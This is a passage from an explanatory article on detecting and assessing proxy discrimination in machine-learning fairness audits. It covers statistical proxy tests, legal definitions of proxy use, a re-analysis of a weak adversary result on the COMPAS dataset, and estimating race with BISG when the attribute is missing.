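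| Native country: Haiti | Black | 66.8% | 75 | 96.0% | Proxy |
| Native country: Japan | Asian or Pacific Islander | 37.9% | 92 | 57.6% | Proxy |
| Native country: Ecuador | Other race | 13.7% | 45 | 26.7% | Proxy |

The test flagged private household service, an occupation that 0.5% of people have, and passed marriage to a civilian spouse, a status that 46% have. An adversary predicting sex would have an AUC of 0.50 if given only whether each person had that occupation, and 0.73 if given only whether each person had that marital status. The marital status matters more to a lender worried about overall differences between men and women, but a lender worried that its model might single out a small set of people should look at the occupation too.

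A value can be flagged even if most people with it are outside the group. About a quarter of people born in Ecuador gave their race as "other", compared with 0.8% of everyone in the file, so being born there is still strong evidence of belonging to that group. For white people, who make up 85.5% of the file, the threshold was 99.1%, and no value reached it.

### Region size and false alarms

For a numerical feature, the result depends on how finely the experimenter divides its values into regions. If one region covers the whole file, the group's share in that region equals its overall share, so the test flags nothing. At the other extreme, giving each record its own region makes every share 0 or 1, and the test flags everything.

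A large region can hide a small pocket of borrowers who all belong to the group. Suppose the group makes up 20% of the file, and the 1% of borrowers with incomes close to a certain figure are all members. In a region that contains those borrowers and a representative 9% of the file drawn from the rest, the group's share is only about 27%.

Small regions cause false alarms because the test picks out the highest of many noisy shares. Cutting 10,000 records into regions of five gives 2,000 regions. If the feature has nothing to do with the group, the probability that a given region consists entirely of members is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, but there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 2,000 regions does.

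Sharma therefore recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious estimate of each share, the lower end of a 95% one-sided interval. For five members out of five, this lower limit is 0.69, below the threshold of 0.826. A region needs at least ten people, all of them members, to trigger the test. With 1,000 regions of ten people, the chance of that happening by luck is about 1 in 10,000.

The interval allows a 5% error for each region separately, so anyone who searches many regions, features and groups still needs to confirm their findings on other records. Very small categories remain doubtful in any case. Sharma left out Laos and Cambodia, which had 23 and 28 people in the Adult dataset, although both passed the threshold for Asian or Pacific Islander.

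The boundaries matter too, because a pocket that spans two regions is diluted in both. Overlapping regions avoid this but add many more comparisons. Since the test uses one feature at a time, no choice of regions would reveal the nurses and drivers.

### Whether a model uses the proxy

The methods so far show what someone could learn from the data. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy from its use as one. Postcode can be a proxy for race because of where people live, even if a model doesn't use it that way when making decisions. Tschantz also warns that there are so many ways to measure capacity that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy.

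*Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the features contain information about S that the model doesn't use. The dataset has three independent features, and only the third is related to S, so an adversary trained on the features could predict S. The outcome depends on the first two features, and the model gives the third a weight of zero, so its value doesn't affect the model's predictions.

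The simplest way to check whether a model uses a suspected proxy is to change the proxy and see whether the model's decision changes. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) does this for hiring software, scoring each applicant once as usual and once with a list of proxies neutralised. It flags a decision only when the outcome changes, and it needs only two queries per decision. The method misses any proxy that is not on the list. An adversary can help draw up the list, but a complex proxy is hard to neutralise because changing one column at a time may not be enough.

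Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, search for proxies inside the model instead. They treat a model such as a decision tree as a program and break it into its intermediate calculations. They count a calculation as proxy use if it is strongly associated with S and strongly influences the output. To measure influence, they replace the calculation's result for one person with the result for another, chosen at random, and record how often the final decision changes.

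Suppose a bank serves four postcodes with equal numbers of applicants, two entirely white and two entirely Black. If it lends only in the white postcodes, the calculation "lives in a white postcode" identifies race perfectly, and swapping its result for that of a random applicant changes the decision half the time. If the bank instead lends in one white and one Black postcode, swapping results still changes half the decisions, but the calculation "lives in one of these two postcodes" has no association with race. Postcode can identify race equally well in both cases, but only the first involves proxy use.

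The measure of association requires that the calculation predict S and that S predict the calculation. If it required only the first, almost every model would fail, because a large enough set of inputs usually predicts S.

Datta and colleagues tested the method on a decision tree trained to predict income in the Adult dataset without the sex column. The tree's first split was on "relationship", which was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the result. To repair the tree, their program replaced a split on education, further down one branch, with a constant. The split on "relationship" remained but had much less influence on the result.

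The approach needs access to the model's code, and it can miss a proxy that consists of many separate calculations, each with little influence. Yeom and colleagues addressed this for linear regression, where a prediction is a sum of weighted inputs. They define a component as any combination that includes between none and all of each term:

$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_nX_n\beta_n,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le1.$$

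Association is the squared correlation between a component of the model and the protected attribute, and influence is the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. An optimisation program finds the most influential component whose association exceeds a chosen level. If that component has little influence, the model does not use a proxy at that level. A faster, approximate version never misses a proxy but sometimes reports one that isn't there.

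They applied this to a linear copy of the model that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.01, the highest influence was 0.88. When the threshold was raised to 0.05, the highest influence was below 0.01. In the model of community crime rates, the 58-input combination had an association of 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another component had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied far more than the model's predictions did, because other terms cancelled most of its variation.

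Wang, Ustun and Calmon (2018), in *On the Direction of Discrimination*, show how the adversary can help explain a model's disparities. They trained one logistic regression to predict re-arrest in COMPAS and another to predict race from the same five features. They then used both models to calculate which kinds of record would have to become rarer or more common among Black defendants to bring the groups' data and predictions closer together. The required change varied strongly with the number of prior offences and hardly at all with length of stay in jail, which points to prior offences as a source of the disparity.

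### Predicting the group from a model's outputs

An auditor who can't see inside a model can train an adversary to predict protected attributes from the model's outputs. Aalmoes and colleagues did this with a neural network that predicted income from census data without using race or sex. The adversary's balanced accuracy was 0.68 for sex and 0.61 for race when it used the network's estimated probabilities, and 0.58 and 0.56 when it used only the network's yes-or-no decisions.

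A score of 0.58 on yes-or-no decisions corresponds to a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups' selection rates, by the formula behind the disparate impact theorem. The auditor could calculate that gap directly, so the adversary is more useful when the outputs are probabilities.

A high score on the outputs shows that the model's predictions differ between groups, but doesn't identify the features responsible. It also doesn't show that the model is inaccurate. If the groups repay at different rates, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the difference.

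A model can use proxies and still get a low score, because their effects can cancel. Suppose a model adds up points for two features, and one group tends to score high on the first and low on the second, while the other group does the reverse. The totals can have the same distribution in both groups, so group membership can't be predicted from the outputs, even though each feature affects the groups differently.

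Mougan and colleagues detect such cases by training the adversary on Shapley values, which divide each prediction into a contribution from every feature. In this example, the contributions reveal the group even though their sum does not. The contributions add up to the prediction apart from a constant, so if they are independent of S, the predictions must be too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the same test, which also lets the auditor inspect the adversary to see which contributions it used to identify the group.

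### Proxies that are also good predictors

Deleting a proxy can also discard information relevant to the decision, such as what a postcode indicates about the local job market. Sharma measured this loss on California census data. Among people without a high-school diploma, at least 29% gave their race as "some other race alone", compared with 11.7% of everyone. With B = 3, the test flagged education as a proxy for that group. Removing education lowered the AUC of an income model from 0.896 to 0.887.

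As an alternative to removal, Sharma adds a correction to the proxy, calculated from the person's other features. At one setting, this reduced the highest regional rate from 0.29 to about 0.16 and preserved about three quarters of the accuracy that removal would have lost. But the corrected column reveals less only when it is used without the rest of the table. The income model also receives the other features, so a flexible enough model could work out the correction, subtract it and recover the original values.

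### When use of a proxy is discrimination

Legal and technical writers disagree about which uses of a proxy are wrong. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) describes a lenient reading of US credit law that accepts a model if its inputs include neither protected attributes nor proxies for them. Whether a model is acceptable then depends on what counts as a proxy. According to Sharma, the paper cites a narrow definition from the Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with S.

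In the example of the lender with two postcodes, the protected group makes up 40% of borrowers in the first postcode and 20% in the second. Suppose that 60% of the group and 80% of everyone else repay, whichever postcode they live in. Repayment is then 72% in the first postcode and 76% in the second, so postcode predicts repayment. But it doesn't predict repayment among borrowers from the same group, which makes it a proxy under the Federal Reserve's definition. If a weak job market also lowered repayment for both groups in the first postcode, postcode would no longer be a proxy, however strongly it was associated with race. Sharma objects that, under this definition, a feature could be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another.

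*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes a method by Pope and Sydnor that follows similar reasoning. The lender includes S when fitting the model, so that the weights on the other features don't absorb its effect. In the example without the job market, postcode would get a weight of zero. The lender then gives everyone the same value of S when making predictions.

According to Weerts and colleagues, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as using a feature whose predictive power comes from a causal link between S and the outcome. For example, an insurer discriminates by proxy if it uses membership of a patient support group to predict health costs, because it is relying on the members' genetic disease. A hiring model that judges applicants by their vocabulary might disadvantage religious people if education affects both vocabulary and belief, but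 Prince and Schwarcz would not call that proxy discrimination. An adversary can't distinguish these cases because it measures only association.

According to Weerts and colleagues, using a proxy can be direct discrimination under EU law if the proxy has an "inextricable link" to a protected characteristic and significantly influences the person's worse treatment. An organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination. Weaker proxies fall under indirect discrimination, which a proportionate aim can justify.

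The courts have not said exactly how strong the link must be. British judges require everyone disadvantaged by the criterion to have the protected characteristic. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men lost out, so the policy was direct discrimination even though it affected only some men. The EU's Court of Justice has gone further, holding that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

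Two values with nearly the same statistical score can have different legal status. Weerts and colleagues conclude that "Husband" and "Wife" in the Adult dataset are almost certainly inextricably linked to sex, because a person with one value would have the other if their sex were different. All 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but a court would be less likely to accept that link, because the number is small and the Court of Justice has ruled that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin.

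Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test for proxies in the United States and proposes comparing decision tools and favouring the one with the weakest total proxy power. Datta and colleagues leave the judgement to human experts, who review each proxy use that the program finds. They note, for example, that a lender might defend using joblessness as a business necessity even if it is associated with sex. Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt one input in advance. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033. In the crime-rate model, exempting any single input made little difference, because others could take its place.

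Lenders have had to settle these questions themselves. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair lending and found that firms test for discrimination in widely varying ways. Sharma reports from the same study that some of the firms combine statistical checks with discussion and sort variables into green, yellow and red lists.

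## Why the test came out weak on COMPAS

In their 2020 test, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear adversary that predicted race with an accuracy of 0.61 in COMPAS, compared with 0.90 in Adult and 0.94 in the law school data. The low accuracy in COMPAS may be surprising, because the number of prior offences helps explain why models trained on these data treat Black and White defendants differently. The adversary's accuracy for sex in COMPAS was 0.78. Lahoti and colleagues concluded that the protected groups in COMPAS are harder to identify, which fitted their finding that ARL brought no clear improvement there.

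One reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues found the weak result on COMPAS surprising and asked for an explanation. In a reply published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, Lahoti and colleagues said they had not formally studied the question. They added that the score of 0.61 was consistent with earlier work and that the signals in the data were probably too weak to predict the groups well. The earlier work was iFair, a 2019 method for transforming data that Lahoti had developed with Gummadi and Weikum, so the agreement is not fully independent. The matching score also doesn't explain why the result was weak.

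The reply did not satisfy the reviewer, who called the result "not only surprising but also concerning". The reviewer argued that prior records and arrests are racially biased, so if the method can't identify race even from these data, it may miss important groups in many other applications. The NeurIPS meta-review, which summed up the case for acceptance, called a clear explanation "of critical importance" because researchers use COMPAS as a benchmark. The final paper addresses the subject only in a footnote that closely follows the reply.

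The weak result on COMPAS could be due to the sizes of the groups, the choice of columns, the linear adversary or the quality of the label. Readers can check some of these explanations because the data and code are public.

### Group sizes and the coding of race

Le Quy and colleagues give counts for a cleaned version of ProPublica's two-year file that omits defendants whose COMPAS screening was more than 30 days from their arrest. Of the 6,172 people left, 3,175 are Black, 2,103 are White, and 894 are of other races. The group includes 4,997 men and 1,175 women.

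Researchers turn these races into two groups in at least three ways. Zhao and colleagues call their groups Black and white, but the Black share in their data is 51.4%, so the "white" group must include everyone else. mlr3fairness' *COMPAS Dataset*, part of a package for the programming language R, offers a version with only Black and White defendants. AIF360's *CompasDataset*, from another fairness toolkit, compares White defendants with everyone else by default. The same accuracy means something different under each coding:

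| Attribute | Coding | Accuracy in Lahoti and colleagues | Majority-class rate | Possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Black or anyone else | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 to 0.62 |
| Race | Black or White only | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| Race | White or anyone else | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.70 |
| Sex | Male or female | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 to 0.86 |

The adversary beat guessing by about ten percentage points under the first coding and by one under the second. It did worse than guessing under the third.

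The 2020 paper lists its groups as White and Black, which suggests the second coding. However, it gives 7,215 as the number of records, almost the same as the 7,214 in ProPublica's full file. Removing everyone who is neither Black nor White would have left about 6,200, since these two groups make up 86% of the cleaned file.

The preprocessing code that Google (2020) released for ARL also keeps every defendant. It sorts them into Black, White and Other, but when it calculates group weights, it counts everyone who isn't Black as White. By Le Quy and colleagues' counts, about three in ten people in this "White" group are not White.

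The preprocessing code doesn't include the adversary, so how the test coded race is unconfirmed. The test most likely compared Black defendants with everyone else. If the adversary instead predicted all three of the code's race categories, always guessing Black would still be right about 51% of the time.

A score of 0.61 is too far above 0.51 to be luck. If the test used 30% of the file, as the paper's other experiments did, it had about 2,165 records. The standard error of the accuracy is then

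$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61\times0.39}{2165}}\approx0.010,$$

which makes the 95% margin about two points. With only Black and White defendants, the test set would have about 1,850 records and a similar margin, and the one-point gain could easily be chance.

Under the likely coding of race, the published scores don't show that race is harder to predict in COMPAS than in Adult. The adversary's accuracy of 0.90 in Adult was between zero and four percentage points better than guessing. Its accuracy of 0.94 in the law school dataset may have been almost no better than guessing, if Lahoti and colleagues again compared Black people with everyone else. They probably kept students of all races there too, since they used 27,479 records and the full study covered 27,478 students. Much of the apparent contrast between the datasets could come from COMPAS having two groups of nearly equal size.

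For sex, 0.78 is about three points below the score for calling everyone male, or roughly 65 more mistakes on 2,165 records. A linear model can always learn to give everyone the same answer, so a score below the majority-class rate is odd. The model may have learned patterns in the training records that didn't hold in the test records, or its training may have given women extra weight, which would have lowered its accuracy but raised its balanced accuracy. It is impossible to tell from the published figure whether the model learned nothing about sex or a lot.

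### Eight columns, several of them nearly empty

Apart from race, sex and the label, Google's code keeps only eight of the file's columns:

- age in years
- age band (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45)
- number of prior offences
- number of juvenile felonies
- number of juvenile misdemeanours
- number of other juvenile offences
- whether the current charge is a felony or a misdemeanour
- a short description of the charge

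None of these features directly records a person's name, where they live or whom they live with, and none reveals race or sex as clearly as "relationship" indicates sex in the Adult dataset.

The eight columns also contain less information than their number suggests. Age band can be computed from age, and the three juvenile-offence columns are mostly zeros. The training records average 0.07 juvenile felonies, 0.09 juvenile misdemeanours and 0.11 other juvenile offences per person. Because these are counts, at most 7%, 9% and 11% of defendants, respectively, can have an entry above zero. Even if 7% had a juvenile felony and all of them were Black, that column alone would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.57, because the other 93% would all have the same entry.

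The charge description has more than 400 different values, from "Possession of Cocaine" to "Fail To Secure Load", for about 5,000 training records, or about a dozen people per value on average. A linear model has to learn a separate weight for each description, and for rare charges the weight will mostly reflect chance. Some charges may be much more common in one group, but an adversary has few examples to learn this from.

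That leaves age, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and the label as the main sources of information. These overlap too. Le Quy and colleagues found that the chance of re-arrest rises with the number of prior offences and is almost 100% for people with more than 27. They also found that prior offences are related to age and sex.

A rough calculation shows why a few weak columns can't identify people well. Suppose there are k columns, each with the same difference d between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If the columns are independent within each group, the best balanced accuracy is approximately

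$$\Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The re-arrest label has a d of about 0.27 for race. Four independent columns as informative as the label would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 such columns, and 0.90 about 90. If the columns overlap, as they do in COMPAS, the numbers are usually higher still.

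A single strong proxy could replace dozens of weak ones, and the original file may contain some strong ones. *Fairness Week 2* (2025), a course notebook by Bergeron and Hardebolle, shows that the file includes names and dates of birth. First names often reveal sex, and surnames carry some information about race. The file also includes COMPAS risk scores, which Northpointe calculates from defendants' answers to a survey. Le Quy and colleagues report that Black defendants outnumber White ones by four to one among re-arrested people with a high score, compared with three to two in the whole cleaned file.

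Leaving these columns out is reasonable for a model of re-arrest, since nobody should predict crime from a name. But as a result, the 0.61 applies only to eight selected columns and a label, and an adversary with the full file could identify protected groups much better.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) also supports the idea that these columns contain little information about race. The researchers tried to estimate how differently a model treats two groups when most people's group is unknown. For COMPAS, they included only Black and White defendants and used six features: age, prior offences, the three juvenile counts and the seriousness of the charge. For Adult, they tried to infer sex and removed "relationship" because it made the task too easy.

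In one experiment, race was harder to infer in COMPAS than sex was in Adult. With group membership known for 1,000 people in each dataset, the best method's average error in estimating the gap between the groups was 0.16 for COMPAS and 0.08 for Adult. The comparison is imperfect because the attributes differ as well as the data, and the method had 84 inputs for Adult after the data was converted to numbers. But it shows that the difficulty isn't limited to the 2020 experiment.

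### The untested role of the linear adversary

A linear adversary can miss patterns that depend on combinations of columns. In COMPAS, for example, a new arrest might be a stronger sign of race among people with few prior offences than among people with many, but a linear model would give it the same weight in both cases.

Lahoti and colleagues reported only a linear adversary, so we don't know whether a stronger one would have done much better. Fabris and colleagues inferred race with logistic regression and support vector machines, but their study doesn't settle this either, because for COMPAS they reported errors in the estimated gap between groups, not a balanced accuracy or AUC for race. Wang, Ustun and Calmon also used a linear model, a logistic regression that predicted race from five COMPAS features. The agreement with iFair is no reason to think that 0.61 is the most any model could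 achieve.

A stronger model might do better because age and prior offences are both counts with a wide range, and their relationship with race may not be linear. The age bands give a linear model some help with age, but nothing similar helps it with prior offences. However, the juvenile columns are mostly zeros and most charge descriptions are rare, so a flexible model may have too few examples to learn complicated patterns from them.

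The group weights printed in Google's code make it possible to check one combination, sex and re-arrest (the label), because they give the number of training records for each mix of race, sex and re-arrest. Adding sex to the label doesn't improve the best guess about race. For both men and women, the most accurate rule is to guess "Black" for people with a new arrest and "not Black" for the rest. Its accuracy is 0.566, the same as for the label alone. So removing the sex column probably didn't hide a strong interaction with the label, although sex could still interact with age or the type of charge.

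The data and preprocessing code are public, so it would be easy to run boosted trees and a tabular foundation model on the same split. If their balanced accuracy stayed near 0.61, the weak result would more likely be due to the columns than to the linear adversary. If it reached 0.70, the total variation distance between the groups would be at least 0.40, up from the lower bound of 0.22 implied by 0.61, and the linear adversary would have missed nearly half of the detectable difference.

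### What the re-arrest label reveals

Racial differences in re-arrest are almost the same in three versions of the data. The last column of the table shows how well one could predict race from the label alone.

| Source | Comparison | Black defendants re-arrested | Others re-arrested | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, training records | Black or anyone else | 55.1% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
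| Zhao and colleagues | Black or anyone else | 52.9% | 40.0% | 0.56 |
| *08 Bias and Fairness* | Black or White only | 51% | 39% | 0.56 |

The small differences between versions come partly from the choice of records and partly from the definition of the label. ProPublica's file has two labels, and according to mlr3fairness, researchers often prefer the one that covers exactly two years. The stated task in the 2020 paper is to predict re-arrest within two years, but Google's code uses the other label. The choice of label seems to matter little for the test, since the gap between the groups is 12 or 13 points in every version.

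The label alone predicts race with a balanced accuracy of almost 0.57, and the label and features together reach about 0.61. The features may contain more information about race than this four-point gap suggests. They might score close to 0.61 without the label, because prior offences and re-arrest overlap, but their separate score can't be determined from the published joint score.

The average also combines different results for men and women. In Google's training records, police re-arrested 58% of Black men and 44% of other men, a gap of 15 points before rounding. Among women, the rates were 41% and 36%. That five-point gap has a six-point margin of error, so it could be due to chance. The label helps somewhat in identifying Black men but helps little or not at all in identifying Black women, one of the groups for which Lahoti and colleagues reported results.

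The label carries almost as much information about sex as about race. Police re-arrested 51% of men and 39% of women. But the dataset has four men for every woman, so an adversary that maximises accuracy will predict "female" only for a kind of record that is more than four times as common among women as among men. Avoiding re-arrest is only about 1.3 times as common among women. A label with similar information about both attributes can therefore raise accuracy for race by several points without raising it for sex.

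It is unclear whether a more accurate record of reoffending would have made race and sex easier to identify on COMPAS. The label is only one of the test's inputs, and errors in it can make the groups either easier or harder to identify. Lahoti and colleagues suspected that label errors had hurt ARL on COMPAS, but their reason applies to ARL's training, where a method that looks for large prediction errors can mistake people with wrong labels for neglected people.

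Random errors make the label less informative. If a random share ε of each group's labels is wrong, the gap in recorded rates is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, a recorded gap of 13 points would mean a true gap of 22, and error-free labels alone would predict race with a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Removing the errors would help predict race, but would not make it easy. The one-in-five error rate is also only an assumption.

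Racially biased errors can make the label more informative about race. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants and 60% of other defendants reoffend, but police catch 90% of the Black reoffenders and 70% of the others. The recorded rates are then 54% and 42%, close to the real figures in COMPAS. If every reoffense were recorded, the label in this example would carry no information about race, so the whole signal comes from policing. The reviewer was right that biased arrests should leave a trace of race in the data, but that trace can be too faint to identify the race of individuals.

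The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Fabris and colleagues cite research on two ways arrests can misrepresent offending. Police may concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, which raises the number of recorded offences there. People who feel oppressed by the police may also cooperate with them less, which could lower that number. The two effects could partly cancel and leave a smaller gap in the recorded rates than either would produce alone. The test can't separate these effects because the data contain arrests but no independent record of offences.

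### Large differences between groups, poor guesses about individuals

Two groups' criminal records can differ a lot on average without a person's record revealing their group. The reviewer was surprised because they assumed otherwise. In Google's training records, a Black defendant was about 1.3 times as likely to have a new arrest as another defendant. Learning that a defendant has a new arrest raises the probability that they are Black from 51% to 58%, while learning that they don't lowers it to 45%. In both cases, guessing whether the defendant is Black is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

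Prior offences can illustrate the same point with a larger difference. The defendants in the training records have 3.5 prior offences on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. If Black defendants averaged 4.8 and everyone else 2.1, with the same spread in both groups, any model that relied on prior offences would produce large disparities. Yet if the numbers followed a bell curve, the best guess about race from prior offences would have a balanced accuracy of only 0.61. That figure is only a rough guide, because the group averages are invented and real counts are skewed, with many people at zero.

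ProPublica's main finding about the COMPAS tool was that, among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than White defendants. The demonstration *What-If Tool on COMPAS* trains a linear model to predict the tool's risk ratings, and the model shows the same pattern. Judged against who reoffended within two years, the model's accuracy is similar for both groups, but its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags as high risk, is much higher for Black defendants.

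Suppose a model wrongly flagged 42% of such Black defendants and 20% of the others. This would be a serious disparity, since the first group would face about twice the risk of a false alarm. But someone who guessed race from the flag would correctly classify only 42% of the first group and 80% of the second, again a balanced accuracy of 0.61. A model can therefore treat the groups differently even when an adversary's score is near the middle of the scale.

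The evidence best supports two of the explanations. Group sizes explain much of why accuracy was lower than on Adult and the law school data, and why the score for sex was meaningless. The narrow choice of columns is the most likely reason race was not easier to predict in absolute terms, since the inputs had no strong proxy for it and several were nearly empty. The linear adversary may have lowered the score further, but without a stronger one for comparison, the size of any effect is unknown. Poor labels are the least convincing explanation, because the bias that worried the reviewer could just as well have made race easier to predict. Lahoti and colleagues were probably right that the signals were too weak to classify people reliably, though with the likely coding their adversary did find a clear signal of race.

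## Testing when the protected attribute is missing from most records

Training an adversary requires records with known values of S, and scoring it requires more of them. Datasets such as Adult and COMPAS supply both, but the test would be most useful where nobody collected S. A lender without a race column can't compare its approval rates by race, so it has more reason to test whether its other columns reveal race. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, explains that car lenders and other non-mortgage lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity. Other organisations can ask for it but may get few answers. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that the networking site LinkedIn has race or ethnicity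 for about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey.

The missing values can come from a small self-reported sample, an outside dataset, or estimates based on names and addresses.

### Self-reported samples and outside datasets

US lenders may still ask applicants to state their race voluntarily to check compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). With answers from 1,000 randomly chosen borrowers, a lender could run the standard test unchanged. If the protected group made up 10% of them and the adversary correctly classified 70% of each group, cross-validation would estimate balanced accuracy with a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a strong proxy, but not to rule out a weak one.

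The result applies to the whole file only if the people who answer the survey resemble those who don't. In the earlier two-postcode example, the protected group makes up 400 of 1,000 borrowers in the first postcode and 200 of 1,000 in the second, and the best balanced accuracy is 0.62. Suppose 5% of the group's members in the first postcode answer the survey, and 10% of all other borrowers do. The respondents then include 20 group members from each postcode, and the best balanced accuracy among respondents is 0.54.

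If willingness to answer depended on group alone, balanced accuracy would still be correct, because it depends only on how the features are distributed within each group. If willingness depended on postcode alone, the lender could correct the score by giving more weight to respondents from postcodes where few people answered. In the example it depends on both, and the lender can't tell this from the answers alone.

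People's willingness to disclose a protected attribute may depend on their group. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, Fabris and colleagues cite a field study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and Black patients were less comfortable than white patients on average. LinkedIn tried to correct its survey for self-selection. According to Osoba and colleagues, the corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.

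An outside dataset must contain S and the same features as the lender's data, recorded the same way, and those features must be related to S as they are among the lender's borrowers. US mortgage lenders record race, so a credit card company could train an adversary on public mortgage applications. This would show how well income and location predict race among mortgage applicants, who may differ from people applying for cards. It would not test columns that only the card company has, such as spending. An outside dataset also rarely contains the lender's label, so the adversary usually has to predict S from X alone.

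### Estimates from surname and address

The most common way to estimate race in US lending and health research is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines what a person's surname and neighbourhood each suggest about their race:

1. Look up the surname in a table of how many people with that name belong to each racial or ethnic group. According to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the US Census Bureau's 2010 list covers about 160,000 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers.
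2. Match the address to a small census area and find what share of each group's national population lives there.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

With n for the surname, g for the area and r for the group, the formula is

$$P(r\mid n,g)=\frac{P(r\mid n)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid n)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

For simplicity, suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with a borrower's surname are Black and 70% are white. Six of every 100,000 Black residents of the country live in the borrower's area, as do two of every 100,000 white residents. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate of living in the area gives 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 for Black and 0.70 × 2 = 1.4 for white. The probability that the borrower is Black is therefore 1.8/(1.8 + 1.4), or 56%, up from 30% based on the surname alone.

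The multiplication assumes that surname and location are independent within each group. This assumption fails if, for example, Black people with this surname live mostly in another part of the country. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites Greengard and Gelman, who analyze the resulting bias and propose reducing it with voter files that show surnames and locations together. BISG also assumes that the lender's customers resemble the other residents of their area, but people who apply for a particular loan may not.

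The estimates rank people well for the largest groups. *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* cites concordance statistics (equivalent to AUC) of 0.93 for white and Black people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 0.95 for Hispanic people. The estimates do worse for other groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes a study of datasets that assigned race in various ways, including by estimation, and misclassified over 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native.

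BISG estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group, and adding up these probabilities across people gives the expected size of each group. For example, a hundred borrowers who each have a 56% probability of being Black add 56 to the expected number of Black borrowers, without anyone having to decide which of them are Black. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* notes that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records.

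### How errors in the estimates distort the test

An adversary trained on estimated values of S may learn to predict the estimates rather than S itself. Suppose one neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and another has 30 from A and 70 from B. An estimator that uses only the neighbourhood assigns everyone in the first to A and everyone in the second to B. An adversary that receives postcode can reproduce these assignments perfectly and score 1.00, but its predictions match people's actual group only 70% of the time. The perfect score is circular because the labels were derived from information the adversary also receives, as with the tweets whose race labels came partly from the words in them.

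The adversary can be trained on estimates of race if necessary, but it should be scored only on people who have stated their own race. It may perform worse than one trained on stated race, but a high score can't come from copying the estimator's mistakes. Removing postcode from the adversary's inputs is a worse solution, because house prices or the nearest branch can reveal the same neighbourhood. It would also remove a proxy that the test should detect.

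Estimates from surnames alone are less circular if the adversary doesn't receive names, but their errors usually lower the score. Suppose 80% of the people whom the estimator assigns to B belong there, as do 10% of those it assigns to A. If the errors are unrelated to the adversary's predictions within each true group, the measured score b′ and the true score b satisfy

$$2b'-1=(0.80-0.10)(2b-1).$$

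The earlier adversary, with a balanced accuracy of 0.765, would appear to score 0.69. The lender could measure the estimator's error rates on a small self-reported sample and use them to undo the reduction.

Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no assignments causes a related distortion in the search for revealing regions of a feature. Sharma points out that the average estimated membership in a region moves towards the group's overall share, so a real proxy can fall below the threshold. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the file, and the estimator gives its members an average probability of 0.60 and everyone else 0.10. In a region where 90% of people are members, the average estimate is

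$$0.90\times0.60+0.10\times0.10=0.55,$$

provided the estimates depend on the region only through membership. This is far below the threshold of 0.826 from the earlier example. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to the value that a true proxy would be expected to reach, which in this case is about 0.51. Postcode needs separate treatment because the BISG estimate depends on it directly.

### What estimated groups can show about disparities

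A lender may want to measure the gap between groups' approval rates as well as how well its columns can be used to identify group membership. The two problems are closely related because an adversary's balanced accuracy depends on the gap between how often it assigns members of each group to B. Anything that biases a measured gap can therefore also bias the adversary's score.

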